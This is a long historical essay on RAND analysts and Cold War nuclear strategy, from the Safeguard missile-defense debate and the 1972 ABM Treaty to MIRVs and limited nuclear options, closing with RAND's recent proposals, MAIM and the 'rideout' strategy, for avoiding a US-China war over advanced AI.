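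Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviets would be able to retarget in this way. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to believe that either country did so. Doty thought the technique very unlikely to work reliably, since it meant choosing standby missiles and changing their targets within seconds. Wohlstetter and Rathjens also differed in other assumptions, including how well the silos would withstand a blast.

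Doty's more important criticism was that Safeguard made sense only if the Soviet force was about the size Wohlstetter had assumed. Against far fewer than 500 missiles, enough Minutemen would survive without Safeguard, and a much larger force would overwhelm it. The Soviets could wait until they had more missiles. Wohlstetter's defenders could answer that even a few years of protection were worth having if an attack was most likely in those years, but this argument required much more confidence about its timing than anyone had.

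In August 1969 the vice president broke a tie in the Senate's critical vote, saving Safeguard 51 to 50. The Soviets never deployed 500 SS-9s. In April 1972 the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) claimed that the threats were fading further into the future or vanishing. That was too optimistic, because in the mid-1970s the Soviets began to deploy newer missiles with several accurate warheads, which could threaten Minuteman. Wohlstetter had seen a real danger, but it came later than he had warned and from different missiles.

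### The inquiry into the testimony

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The society published its findings in September 1971. It largely supported Wohlstetter's calculation and criticized six scientists, none of whom were members. Five of its twelve council members objected that the society should not judge individuals in this way.

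Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg issued a 26-page reply to the report, which had described testimony by Safeguard's critics as inappropriate, misleading or factually wrong. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) quotes them calling the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" that they knew of.

Doty, a Harvard biochemist active in arms control, sympathized with the critics but accepted that Rathjens had made small errors. He objected that the society had examined the need for Safeguard in great detail but had hardly considered whether it would work. He also thought it had judged the two sides by different standards. The society's committee wrote nine pages suggesting how the Soviets might retarget their missiles, although Wohlstetter had not claimed that they could do it yet. But when the physicist Wolfgang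 Panofsky doubted that the Soviets could pin American missiles in their silos by exploding warheads overhead, the committee said he must show that every reasonable version of the tactic would fail.

Among the well-informed people Doty knew, nearly everyone who had favored missile defense liked the report, and everyone who had opposed missile defense criticized it. Wohlstetter's arithmetic was probably better than his opponents', but it couldn't settle whether Safeguard was worth building. That depended on how well its radars would survive, how the Soviets would respond, and whether American submarines and bombers would be enough of a deterrent if most of the Minuteman missiles were destroyed. Doty pointed out that, unlike the operations researchers of the Second World War, analysts of nuclear war could not check their assumptions against real bombing raids.

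### The treaty of 1972

The Soviet position on missile defense began to change around the time of McNamara's September 1967 announcement. Doty partly credits private discussions between American and Soviet scientists. The American plan to build a defense may also have made limits more attractive to Moscow, as Nixon's officials later claimed when they called Safeguard a bargaining chip. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969.

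Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It prohibited nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. An interim agreement signed with the treaty imposed a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea.

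The treaty also restricted large radars, which take years to build and are easy for satellites to see. In 1991, when the two governments were considering small defenses against other countries, Kent, then at RAND, showed why this mattered. He imagined 1,000 American warheads attacking 1,000 Soviet targets, defended by 200 interceptors that would each hit 70 percent of the time. If the defenders cannot tell where each warhead is going, they save about 14 percent of the targets' total value, and decoys reduce this to 11 percent or less. But if they have radars far enough forward to see which warheads are heading for the most valuable targets, they can concentrate on those and save about 32 percent, more than twice as much with the same interceptors.

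The ABM Treaty was the clearest example among the agreements in this history of governments adopting an idea for restraint. Each country gave up missile defenses it could have built and accepted that the other could destroy it. Kent's cost comparison was one important reason for thinking this a good bargain. The science advisers also doubted that a defense would work at all, and opponents in the Senate had come within one vote of stopping Safeguard.

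### Several warheads on one missile

The 1972 agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads, each aimed at a different target. If it carries m warheads, and each has a chance p of destroying a silo, the missile destroys on average

m × p silos

If each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying a silo, a missile with one warhead destroys 0.8 silos on average, and a missile with three destroys 2.4. An attacker therefore uses up more missiles than it destroys with single-warhead missiles, and fewer with three-warhead missiles.

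Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles in silos. With one warhead per missile, A can fire its whole force and destroy 800 of B's missiles. B then has 200 left and A has none. With three warheads per missile, A needs to fire only 334 missiles to aim one warhead at every silo. It again destroys 800 missiles, but it still has 666 of its own, with about 2,000 warheads, while B has 200 missiles with 600 warheads. B could get the same result by firing first, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike before the other does. Schelling had argued in 1960 that large, equal forces were safer than small ones, but he assumed one warhead per missile in his calculations.

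The example leaves out submarines, which neither country could reliably find. American submarines could have devastated the Soviet Union even if every Minuteman were lost, so multiple warheads did not by themselves create a first-strike capability. But they made missiles in silos more dangerous to the enemy and more tempting to attack, because destroying one missile now removed several warheads.

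The United States deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in 1970, partly to get past Soviet defenses. The ABM Treaty later sharply limited those defenses, but the MIRV programs continued. Each government had proposed a MIRV ban that the other would not accept. The American proposal called for inspectors on Soviet soil, while the Soviet proposal left testing unrestricted, which would have allowed the Soviets to catch up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

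RAND's analysts studied the potentially destabilizing effects of MIRVs, as Levine notes in RAND's anniversary volume. In the early 1970s William Hoehn and Russell Shaver also helped the Air Force work out what SALT would mean for it. Meanwhile, other RAND work showed how to make missiles more accurate, particularly by correcting their onboard guidance with radio signals that were hard to jam. Digby lists this among the suggestions the Air Force received well.

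The two lines of work conflict because greater accuracy increases p, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo. Under the formula behind Wohlstetter and Hoffman's reasoning, halving a warhead's average miss distance raises a 30 percent chance to 76 percent. A missile with three such warheads then destroys about 2.3 silos on average instead of 0.9. Better guidance can therefore make a poor first-strike missile into a good one without any change that a satellite could count.

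The case for accuracy was serious. An accurate missile can destroy a military target with a smaller warhead and kill fewer people nearby, and accurate conventional weapons might replace nuclear ones altogether. Levine's list of arms control research includes the stabilizing effects of precise conventional weapons. But the Soviets couldn't know whether the Americans would use accuracy to spare civilians or to destroy Soviet missile silos.

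### Schlesinger and limited options

James Schlesinger, an economist, belonged to RAND's group of arms control analysts from the early 1960s until he joined the government in 1969. RAND had been studying limited nuclear war since the late 1950s, when Fritz Sallagar's team analyzed a hypothetical conflict in Iran. Schlesinger took up the subject in the late 1960s and continued to pursue it in government. He ran the Atomic Energy Commission and, briefly, the Central Intelligence Agency before he became defense secretary in July 1973.

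On January 17, 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which directed military planners to prepare attacks much smaller than the existing war plan allowed. If deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the war early, on acceptable terms and with as little escalation as possible. A small strike was meant to show the Soviets that the United States would resist but wanted to hold back. The military would keep other weapons in reserve, and if the war could not be stopped, it would try to prevent the Soviet Union from recovering quickly as a major power.

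Others had started this process before Schlesinger. Nixon had complained in 1970 that a president might have no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, and a Pentagon panel under John Foster, the former Livermore director, had been reviewing the plans since early 1972. Schlesinger pushed the policy through and defended it in public. He announced the change a week before Nixon signed the memorandum.

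The case for limited options, which was partly about Europe, extended Kaufmann's argument that a less horrifying threat is easier to believe. By the 1970s the Soviets could retaliate against American cities whatever the United States did, so they had little reason to expect a president to destroy their cities over an invasion of West Germany or an attack on a few American bases. If deterrence failed anyway, a small strike left some chance of stopping before both societies were destroyed, and it did not require destroying most of the Soviet force, as Kaufmann's counterforce campaign did.

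Critics thought that a president who believed a nuclear war could be kept small would be more likely to start one. As with Kaufmann's plan, the limits would hold only if Moscow cooperated, and there was little sign in Soviet military writing that it would. Even a limited attack could also kill a great many people. In 1974 Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on all the American missile fields might kill about 800,000. After a panel of outside experts convened for Congress questioned the assumptions behind that figure, the Pentagon produced new estimates in the millions.

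The strongest objection was to the weapons Schlesinger wanted along with the options. He asked Congress for better guidance and a more powerful warhead for the Minuteman III missile. He said the United States was not seeking the ability to launch a disarming first strike and could not get it, because of Soviet submarines. But the United States was deploying 550 of these missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads in total. By the figures in the accuracy example, halving the average miss distance would raise the number of Soviet silos these warheads could destroy from about 500 to about 1,250, out of roughly 1,600.

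Adding the option to use fewer weapons was a reasonable response to a war plan that gave a president almost no choice short of catastrophe. But limited strikes needed only a small number of accurate missiles, whereas the United States improved its whole missile force. This largely revived counterforce, and gave the Soviets much the same reason to worry as the Air Force's counterforce plans had in 1962.

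### Marshall and Iklé in government

Schlesinger also brought in Andrew Marshall, an economist who had been at RAND since about 1950 and had succeeded Schlesinger as its director of strategic studies. In October 1973 Schlesinger made him the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American and foreign military strength over long periods. Marshall held the post until 2015.

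In a 1972 RAND report, Marshall had proposed treating the arms race as a long competition between two large organizations. He argued that Soviet forces reflected habits, internal rivalries and old fears as well as rational responses to American weapons. He therefore wanted the United States to learn how Soviet institutions behaved and compete where it had an advantage, so that the Soviets would have to spend more to keep up.

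American bombers were the usual example. The Soviets had long feared air attack, and McNamara projected that in 1976 they would have at least 1,440 batteries of antiaircraft missiles, compared with 116 for the United States. The argument, which also suited the Air Force, was that if keeping some bombers in service made the Soviets spend heavily on air defense, they could not spend that money on missiles aimed at American cities.

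Marshall's approach sought an advantage over the Soviet Union. McNamara had opposed missile defense because the Soviets would respond to it, whereas Marshall wanted to choose weapons partly for the response they would cause. If the Soviets responded by buying antiaircraft guns, the result could be fairly harmless. But a weapon that drained the Soviet budget by threatening Soviet missiles or submarines might also make a first strike more tempting, and Marshall's method included no way to rule out such weapons.

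Fred Iklé's career is a less clear case of an analyst carrying restraint into government than it first appears. Nixon appointed him to lead the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1973, after Senator Henry Jackson and other critics of SALT had pressed the administration to weaken the agency. It had lost much of its budget and many senior staff, and its director no longer led the SALT delegation, a role Iklé's predecessor had held.

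Iklé also disagreed with the thinking behind the ABM Treaty. In a January 1973 *Foreign Affairs* article, he attacked the idea that peace should rest on each side's readiness to kill the other's civilians. He wanted forces that did not have to be fired quickly and could be aimed at military targets. His interest in slower-firing forces continued his work on accidents, since a government that can wait is less likely to act on a false alarm. His view of the value of accurate weapons was close to Schlesinger's.

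At the agency, Iklé was skeptical of Soviet compliance with arms agreements and gave much of his attention to preventing more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He pressed for tighter controls on exports of reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, because a country could build one for its power industry and later use the plutonium in bombs. The agency paid Wohlstetter, who had left RAND, to study how close civilian nuclear programs could bring countries to a weapon. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as a necessary step in nuclear power. Iklé's agency, Congress and the shock of India's 1974 nuclear test were among the influences on that decision.

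Iklé left the agency in 1977. He returned to government in 1981 as the Pentagon's senior policy official under Ronald Reagan and supported research on a new missile defense. In 1988 he and Wohlstetter chaired a government commission that recommended more precise weapons and more selective ways of using them.

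## Did the analysts change policy or supply reasons for it?

Scholars disagree about how much the nuclear strategists influenced policy. Some think the strategists changed how the American and Soviet governments saw nuclear weapons, and that this led to the ABM Treaty. Others think officials acted for political reasons and used the strategists' ideas to explain what they had done. It is hard to choose between these views, because an official may adopt an idea for his own reasons and still do something he would never have thought of without it.

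### An expert community and its idea

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that American strategists and scientists formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt, in this case arms control. Adler thinks these experts had unusual power because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a president thinking about a nuclear exchange had only theories and models to draw on.

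In Adler's account, the idea of arms control evolved in stages. American experts worked out the theory in the late 1950s. The American government then chose it over rival ideas, including complete disarmament and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and used it as the basis for negotiating with Moscow. The idea spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty. Adler stresses that the experts formed a national community, with Americans developing the theory at home and then exporting it.

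Much of Adler's evidence concerns people and publications. The same few dozen experts served on government panels, attended the same summer studies and wrote for the same volumes. A revised edition of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control sold out its printing of 20,000 copies in 1961, which was unheard of for such a specialized work. He also cites Schelling, who told a House committee in March 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become "the primary criterion" for choosing weapons and designing an agreement with the Soviets.

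This is good evidence that the idea spread, but weaker evidence that it changed policy. Schelling was describing the success of his own theory, and a year later the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads, which made missiles in silos more tempting targets. The community Adler described was also much wider than RAND, so its influence was not necessarily RAND's.

Adler describes the community as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, but they disagreed about missile defense, his main example. Wohlstetter, whose RAND studies are part of Adler's story, campaigned for the Safeguard missile defense system. Herman Kahn also favored missile defense and complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defense or advised the government part-time opposed it. If the community's founders could reach opposite conclusions about missile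 defense, their shared theory cannot fully explain why governments limited it.

Adler also gives politicians a large role, since they chose among the experts' ideas, so his view is closer to his critics' than it first appears.

### Reasons for what officials already wanted

In *Blind Oracles* (2007), the historian Bruce Kuklick credits the strategists with much less influence. He contends that the thinkers who affected policy most, such as Kissinger, were those who understood politics and power. Many other brilliant people played a minor part, and at best provided a rationale for policies that officials had adopted for political reasons. Robert Heineman, reviewing the book, found this unsettling and thought it destroyed some old beliefs about the importance of academic thought. Publishers Weekly suggested that students of the Cold War would find Kuklick's treatment of nuclear doctrine familiar.

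Kuklick's view fits McNamara's use of assured destruction against the Air Force's requests. It fits the 1950s less well, and in *Blind Oracles* Kuklick himself calls his chapter on RAND up to 1961 "RAND in opposition". When Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that its overseas bases were a mistake, they were not justifying what the generals already wanted.

It can also be unclear what an official wanted before the experts arrived. McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, heard two briefings on nuclear war within weeks, and used both. He certainly wanted control over the armed services, but that goal did not commit him to sparing Soviet cities in a war.

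Wilson makes a narrower charge, that after Schelling introduced the word "stability" in 1958, other strategists took it up by "stapling the idea onto policies already decided". Kaufmann did not mention stability in his 1954 essay on deterrence, but in the fall of 1958 he argued for better-protected forces because deterrence had "become essentially unstable". Brodie quoted Schelling's definition in 1959 and Kissinger was using the same language by 1960, but RAND had already been recommending shelters and dispersal for years.

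Wilson's dates show that the recommendations came before the word, so the word cannot have caused them. But Wohlstetter and Kaufmann were mostly giving new reasons for their own proposals, some of which the Air Force had rejected, so Wilson's evidence does not show that they were serving officials. The reasoning was also older than the word, since Wohlstetter and Hoffman had described trigger-happy governments in 1954.

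Even when strategists adopted the word "stability" for convenience, it could also restrict what they proposed. Once they had agreed that stability was the goal, anyone proposing a weapon had to explain why it would not make a first strike more tempting. Wohlstetter could defend Safeguard on those terms more easily than anyone could defend a shield for cities.

### Treaties without stability

In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the historian James Cameron starts from Schelling's complaint in the winter of 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since 1972. Schelling's objection was that negotiators argued about numbers of missiles and ignored accuracy, speed and the number of warheads available for each target. Cameron's explanation is that the governments put other aims ahead of stability. They were trying to prevent war by containing political dangers that threatened them both,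 and to preserve their own dominance.

Cameron reads the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 largely as a settlement about Germany. The Soviets feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and try to change its borders. A ban on atmospheric tests made it much harder for any country without a bomb to develop one. In talks around the treaty, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also agreed to keep a sizable army in Germany more or less permanently.

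The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, owed even less to theories of surprise attack. McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon get nuclear weapons, and China, one of the seven, tested a bomb in October 1964. A nuclear-armed India or Israel would be harder for either superpower to influence and might drag them both into a war. Schelling's model of two frightened governments hardly applies to this problem.

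The White House sped up the talks that led to the 1972 agreements to show that Nixon's diplomacy was working. He badly needed a success. By late 1970 the war in Vietnam was going poorly, his approach to China had stalled, and Congress was reluctant to pay for new nuclear weapons while the Soviets were building hundreds of missiles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* reports that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. Kissinger said in a meeting that crises had been caused by political conditions, "not by the arms race as such".

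Cameron also answers Schelling's complaint. The United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, and it believed that better weapons made this promise more credible. McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. If the allies felt safe, they were less likely to build their own bombs. A more accurate missile could therefore make a Soviet-American crisis more dangerous and still help to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

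Cameron explains better than Adler why governments signed these treaties and why they did so when they did, but he explains the treaties' terms less completely. A president who wanted a success in Moscow could have signed many kinds of agreement, but Nixon signed a permanent treaty that left American cities open to attack and restricted large radars. Arms control experts had spent years working out why such limits might be worth having. The best reply is that the Soviets wanted above all to limit American missile defenses because they feared American technology, and they didn't need a theory of arms control to want that.

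### The Navy and the science advisers

Missile submarines, the least vulnerable part of the American nuclear force, owed little to RAND. In 1955 a government panel under James Killian recommended, among many other things, that the United States develop a sea-based missile. Adler notes that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later called the panel's report one of the most influential in the history of American nuclear policy. Also in 1955, the Navy set up an office to build such a missile, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. By 1972 the United States had 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

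The Navy had an obvious motive for promoting missile submarines, since SAC was getting most of the money for nuclear weapons. But the result was close to what Schelling recommended, because the Soviets could not find the submarines and the early Polaris missiles were not accurate enough to threaten protected silos. RAND's analysts had mostly argued against the Navy's claim that submarines were nearly all the country needed. The United States adopted its best unilateral stability measure largely because the Navy and the Air Force were competing, and it would probably have done so without RAND.

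The president's science advisers were more direct rivals to RAND in bringing ideas about restraint into government. After Sputnik, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee. Most of its 18 original members were physicists and engineers, and none came from RAND's group of strategists. They reported to the president rather than to an armed service, so generals could not control who heard their conclusions.

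Some people drew very different lessons from the work that worried RAND. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, which had called for more missiles. He later wrote that the study had convinced him it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a nuclear war if the Soviets kept trying to match the American effort. In 1964 he and Herbert York, another original member of the committee, published an article, which Paul Nitze called "outrageous", arguing that the arms race had no technical solution.

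The science advisers were closer to the president than RAND was on several decisions that favored restraint. Killian pursued the test ban under Eisenhower, and Wiesner gave Kennedy options for weapon locks. Their access did not guarantee success. Johnson's administration announced a missile defense in 1967 despite the scientists' doubts, and Nixon abolished their committee in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed his programs.

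### How the argument reached Moscow

American scientists also took their arguments directly to Soviet colleagues. The Pugwash conferences, first held in the Canadian village of that name in 1957, brought together scientists who attended as individuals rather than official delegates. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defense could intensify the arms race. RAND's specialists on the Soviet military had written the year before that Soviet planners seemed uninterested in technical arms control.

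A smaller group of Americans and Soviets, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years starting in 1965. By 1971, limiting missile defense was the Soviet government's top priority in the arms control negotiations. Doty later gave the group's private discussions some of the credit for this, but he had organized many of them himself.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista offers more independent evidence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews. He argues that contacts between scientists affected Soviet policy, and that the Soviet system helps explain how. Very few people could reach the leadership with a new idea, but if one of them persuaded the leader, the government could act quickly because opponents had no free press or independent legislature they could use to fight back.

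The test ban talks include a fairly clear example of an idea moving this way. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring a ban with sealed, automatic seismic stations ("black boxes"). That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The scientists had changed the Soviet offer, but the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections.

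The evidence on missile defense is less clear. Adler lists several other reasons for the Soviets to sign the ABM Treaty in 1972. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, they wanted recognition as equals, and they hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. Kosygin had rejected McNamara's argument in 1967, but the Soviets became keen on limits after Congress funded an American system. A government acting purely from self-interest might have done the same.

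Soviet thinking may also have been changing independently. Western scholars date a shift in Soviet military doctrine to either 1964–65 or the end of 1966, both before McNamara lectured Kosygin at Glassboro. In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favor of the American proposal to limit missile defenses. He had not been to Pugwash meetings, but his own secret work had given him good reason to doubt that a defense could stop a large attack.

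Pugwash and Doty's group probably helped Soviet officials understand what the Americans were proposing and gave Soviet skeptics of missile defense some useful arguments. They are less likely to have persuaded a government that would otherwise have kept building missile defenses.

### Words, targets, budgets and treaties

The disagreement is easier to work through one decision at a time. The table includes decisions for which the dates and documents are good enough to support a judgment.

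| Decision | What the record shows | Analysts' probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| SAC's "fail-safe" procedure, in use by 1958 | RAND recommended in 1956 that bombers turn back unless they received a further order, and SAC adopted the plan | Changed how the force operated |
| Refueling bombers at overseas bases instead of keeping them there, 1953–54 | The Air Force began to change its plans soon after RAND's briefings, but had other reasons to do so | Made the change faster |
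| SIOP-63, 1962 | Ellsberg drafted the guidance after Kaufmann had briefed McNamara | Added options to a plan that already aimed mainly at military targets |
| 1,000 Minuteman missiles | McNamara and the Air Force bargained over the number | Gave both sides arguments |
| Weapon locks, 1962 | Iklé proposed them in 1958, but Congress and Sandia turned the idea into a program | Put the idea forward early |
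| Hotline, 1963 | Several people had proposed it, but the governments agreed only after the Cuban crisis | Helped to keep the idea in circulation |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Khrushchev agreed to leave out underground tests, and tension over Berlin had eased | Small |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon needed an agreement and the Soviets feared American technology | Shaped the terms more than the decision to sign |

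The fail-safe procedure, whose adoption Wilson describes, is RAND's clearest success on this list, but it was an idea that also served military readiness. It let SAC launch bombers on an uncertain warning without committing the country to war, so even a commander who cared only about keeping his force ready had good reason to accept it. SAC's bomber alert had begun by October 1957, months before Schelling introduced the word "stability".

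Analysts could also influence military operations in ways that had nothing to do with restraint. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* connects the American bombing of North Vietnam to Schelling's idea that measured violence could change an enemy's behavior. The link was John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's and a senior Pentagon official, who helped plan a campaign that would escalate in steps. Many people wanted to bomb North Vietnam, including generals who wanted a heavier, faster campaign, so Schelling's theory can explain the gradual pace better than the decision to bomb.

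The analysts had less effect on budgets. They could help an official defend a number, as Enthoven did with assured destruction, but the number rarely came from their theories. The stability argument was strongest against accurate missiles with several warheads, but the United States built them anyway.

The analysts' widest influence was on the language officials used, and this influence also went furthest beyond what officials believed. In June 1972 Nixon told Congress that his agreements with Moscow would "reduce the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear", a line that could have come from Schelling. Cameron finds that in private Nixon shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreements. His administration also pressed ahead with a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, partly to win the Defense Department's approval for the agreements.

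## RAND's proposals for stability in the race to advanced AI

RAND's analysts now study a version of the surprise-attack problem in which the targets are data centers instead of bombers. Chinese leaders might come to believe that the United States was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Fearing that an American government with AGI could dominate China, they might attack the American program first. American leaders might reason the same way about China. According to RAND's *Stability*, researchers at its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI are developing strategies to prevent such a war. Some of these strategies borrow openly from the Cold War.

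### Why attack a data center

A simplified example, which is not RAND's, shows what a government would have to weigh. It puts the chance that its rival's AI program will let the rival dominate it at p, and the loss if that happens at D. An attack would stop the program with probability s and would cost C, including any retaliation. The government attacks if

p × s × D > C

If p is 0.5, s is 0.6, D is 100 and C is 20, attacking prevents an expected loss of 30 and causes a loss of 20. The government therefore attacks, even though it sees only an even chance that the rival will dominate it.

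RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert such an attack in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A country can harden, hide or duplicate its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail. If this lowers s to 0.3, attacking prevents a loss of only 15 and is no longer worth it. A country can also threaten to retaliate, which raises C, although the threat is weak against an untraceable cyberattack or act of sabotage. Or it can reassure its rival, perhaps by being open about its program or sharing technology, which lowers p or D.

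Both p and D are beliefs, and Mueller warns that a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one. A government might attack because it feared a disarming first strike that no AI could carry out. Americans had likewise sincerely feared a missile gap that did not exist.

James Fearon, writing in the same volume, thinks D is smaller than many people suppose. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defense against them. Either task would be very complex and impossible to test realistically, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its computers or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If this belief lowered D to 50, the attack in the example would not be worthwhile. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who might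 use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long, ambiguous one before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps has a point about ambiguity, but her argument holds only if the race is transparent as well as fast, and a government in a close race has good reason to hide what it is doing.

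RAND has also begun playing a game called Breakwater to explore when rivals might attack each other's AI programs, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from these plays. A game like this can reveal possibilities that analysts missed, but its players don't risk the destruction of their cities, as national leaders might.

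### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for preventing a bid for AI dominance came from outside RAND, from an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focused mainly on superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that no great power would let a rival build it unopposed, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would put everyone in danger if it didn't.

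Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expected countries to sabotage any project that threatened to give one country a monopoly. A country might secretly degrade a rival's training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model, or physically damage its data centers. If every government knew this would happen, none would try for a monopoly. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They also suggested building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The rest of their strategy called for keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive with China.

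RAND published a reply that March, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr later restated its objections in his own essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In the example, s is therefore low or C is enormous. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be poor, and there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

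Mazarr also thought the threat might make countries race harder, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could use it to block the attack. Meanwhile, each government would watch the other with near paranoia. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics, some of whom doubted that governments would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. They replied that intelligence agencies and military cyber forces don't need much excuse to spy on a rival's AI and prepare attacks on its data centers, respectively. This is a good reply if MAIM is a forecast, as Delaney partly presents it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. It is a weaker defense of MAIM as a policy, because SAC also prepared attacks on Soviet airfields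 without much encouragement, and RAND's analysts feared that this kind of exposure to attack would make both sides too quick to strike.

Mazarr also argues that Cold War deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM inverts this by requiring both sides to be ready to attack first. He acknowledges that both sides toyed with first-strike weapons during the Cold War. "Toyed" is too mild, since in 1962 the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that a first-strike capability was feasible and desirable. But Mazarr is right that second-strike forces made attacking first so unattractive.

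MAIM also works only if AI projects remain easy to damage. A country that buried its data centers would weaken its rival's threat to damage them, much as a nationwide missile defense could have weakened a rival's ability to retaliate. Anyone who relies on MAIM therefore has a reason to oppose the protection that RAND's analysts recommend.

### Riding out the race

In April 2026 Mueller and David Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, proposed making an attack less worthwhile and less frightening. They argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States, and they blame the belief that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They say the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever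 course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as possible. They state that their strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

In a podcast that RAND (2026) released in September, Mueller compared the race to taking a boat through rapids, where much of the task is surviving. He thinks governments have only limited influence over how fast AI advances and cannot see very far ahead. This helps explain why the strategy doesn't try to slow AI down. It also means the strategy can apply to many kinds of advanced AI, and Mueller says he and Frelinger are not particularly attached to one definition of AGI.

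They took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. They draw mainly on the shift to survivable forces between the 1950s and the late 1960s, which gave leaders more time to decide and made a mistake less likely to be fatal. Frelinger wants a similar shift for AI because he regards time as an asset.

Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would gain China little and wouldn't disrupt American progress. It would also develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that a sudden Chinese advance would be less likely to lead to aggression. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted on a blog two days later, lists measures such as hardening and dispersing facilities, keeping spares and protecting key staff. According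 to the review, Frelinger and Mueller also propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, both of which would coordinate with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office.

The review also lists five assumptions that the strategy attributes to people who favor a sprint to AGI. They are that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly, that they will last, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, and that the disruption to society will remain manageable. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning is like Wohlstetter's when he multiplied a bomber force's chances of clearing each hurdle, and it is a good argument against staking everything on a sprint.

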